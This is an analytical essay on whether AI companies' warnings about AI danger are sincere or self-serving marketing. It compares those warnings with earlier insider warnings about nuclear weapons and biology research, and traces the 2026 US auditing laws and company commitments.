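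Some of the AI companies' warnings came close to their fundraising, which looks bad for them. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reported that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Amodei, published a long essay on AI's dangers. In June 2026, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharpening their warnings as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown days after it confidentially filed to go public.

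Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Investors normally take longer than seventeen days to negotiate a $30 billion deal, so the essay probably did not start the negotiations, though Amodei could have timed it to help them. Companies that often issue warnings and often raise money will also do both around the same time by chance in many cases.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) offers better evidence against the charge. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 per cent or higher. Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Kokotajlo risked losing valuable shares when he left OpenAI, and Coxon gave some up at Anthropic, so a wish to raise share prices is unlikely to explain their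 warnings.

The survey is a weaker reply to Seymour, because academics also gain when their field seems important. But it is hard to explain why researchers would promote their field by warning of extinction when they could talk about curing diseases. The warnings also carry a commercial risk. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some shareholders feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic.

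Both sides can quote Anthropic's share prospectus. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quoted the phrase "existential risk to humanity", and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Lawyers write these sections to protect companies from claims that investors weren't warned, so their length is poor evidence of either fear or salesmanship. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading, found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down, which suggests that Anthropic did not think talk of extinction would sell shares.

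Mowshowitz's reading supports a different complaint. According to the filing, automating AI research is central to the business, and Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The July signers wanted the means to slow that same process. A company can believe its own warning and carry on regardless, which is why critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it. Hypocrisy would be a fair reason to distrust a company's promises, but it wouldn't reduce the danger.

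Even companies that sincerely believe their warnings can be accused of using the danger to write their own rules. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers this the more immediate threat. The investor David Sacks, from the opposite political direction, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but it matters who drafts the regulation, and the weak bill that Anthropic circulated in October gave Stoller's argument some support. The charge applies less to the employees' letters, because SB 1047 would have put its costs on the signers' own employers, most of which opposed it.

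In biology, self-interest mostly gave insiders a reason to reassure governments rather than warn them. Harvard lobbied for lighter rules in 1977, and the influenza researchers of 2012 defended experiments their careers depended on. Officials who discount insiders' warnings as self-interested should be at least as skeptical of their reassurances.

### How early the warnings came

| Warning | Decision or commitment it concerned | Gap | Event that drew attention |
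|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter reaches Roosevelt, October 1939 | Approval to pursue the bomb, January 1942 | 27 months before | War in Europe |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Interim Committee's advice to bomb Japan | 10 days after | None |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, October 1949 | Truman's order of January 1950 | 3 months before | Soviet atomic test |
| Moratorium letter, July 1974 | Growth of a gene-splicing industry | Before it began | None |
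| Cambridge statement, July 2014 | Publication of the bird flu papers | 2 years after | Three laboratory accidents |
| Mirror life article, December 2024 | Creation of a mirror organism | Before anyone could make one | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Companies' spending on frontier AI | Years after it began | Hugging Face breach |

The two warnings that produced limits without an accident, in 1974 and 2024, both came before anyone had much to lose. Being early was not enough, since Bohr also warned early and the hydrogen bomb committee advised before the decision on the bomb, but neither secured limits. By 2026 AI companies had a great deal to lose. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and slower AI development would make those harder to pay for.

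Governments usually act on a late warning only when an event prompts them to. The influenza pause began when it did because of the accidents of 2014, though the scientists' statement helped determine what it covered. Incidents also prompted much of the official activity in the autumn of 2026. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. The commission could have done this without any letter from employees.

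Timing can also wrongly suggest that a warning led to a law. On September 9, the day after Coxon's posts, Newsom signed two California laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Legislators had already passed both, so the posts did not prompt them.

Those laws help explain what Washington produced. Proposals for outside auditing were already worked out that summer. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the FRONTIER Act proposed audits and transparency reports in July, and its sponsors had taken it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. When the White House needed something to announce on September 29, the companies promised to hire independent external auditors and have an independent committee review the findings. The December deadline then set a date for these commitments.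 Kingdon's theory predicts that policymakers will borrow existing proposals in this way.

On pacing, by contrast, the July signers had asked for tools that did not exist yet, so officials who took the request seriously had nothing to adopt.

Attention and a written bill were also not enough in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The election has since changed the makeup of Congress. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Super Intelligence Force has promised its own assessment of AI's risks within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027, a few weeks after the new Congress meets.
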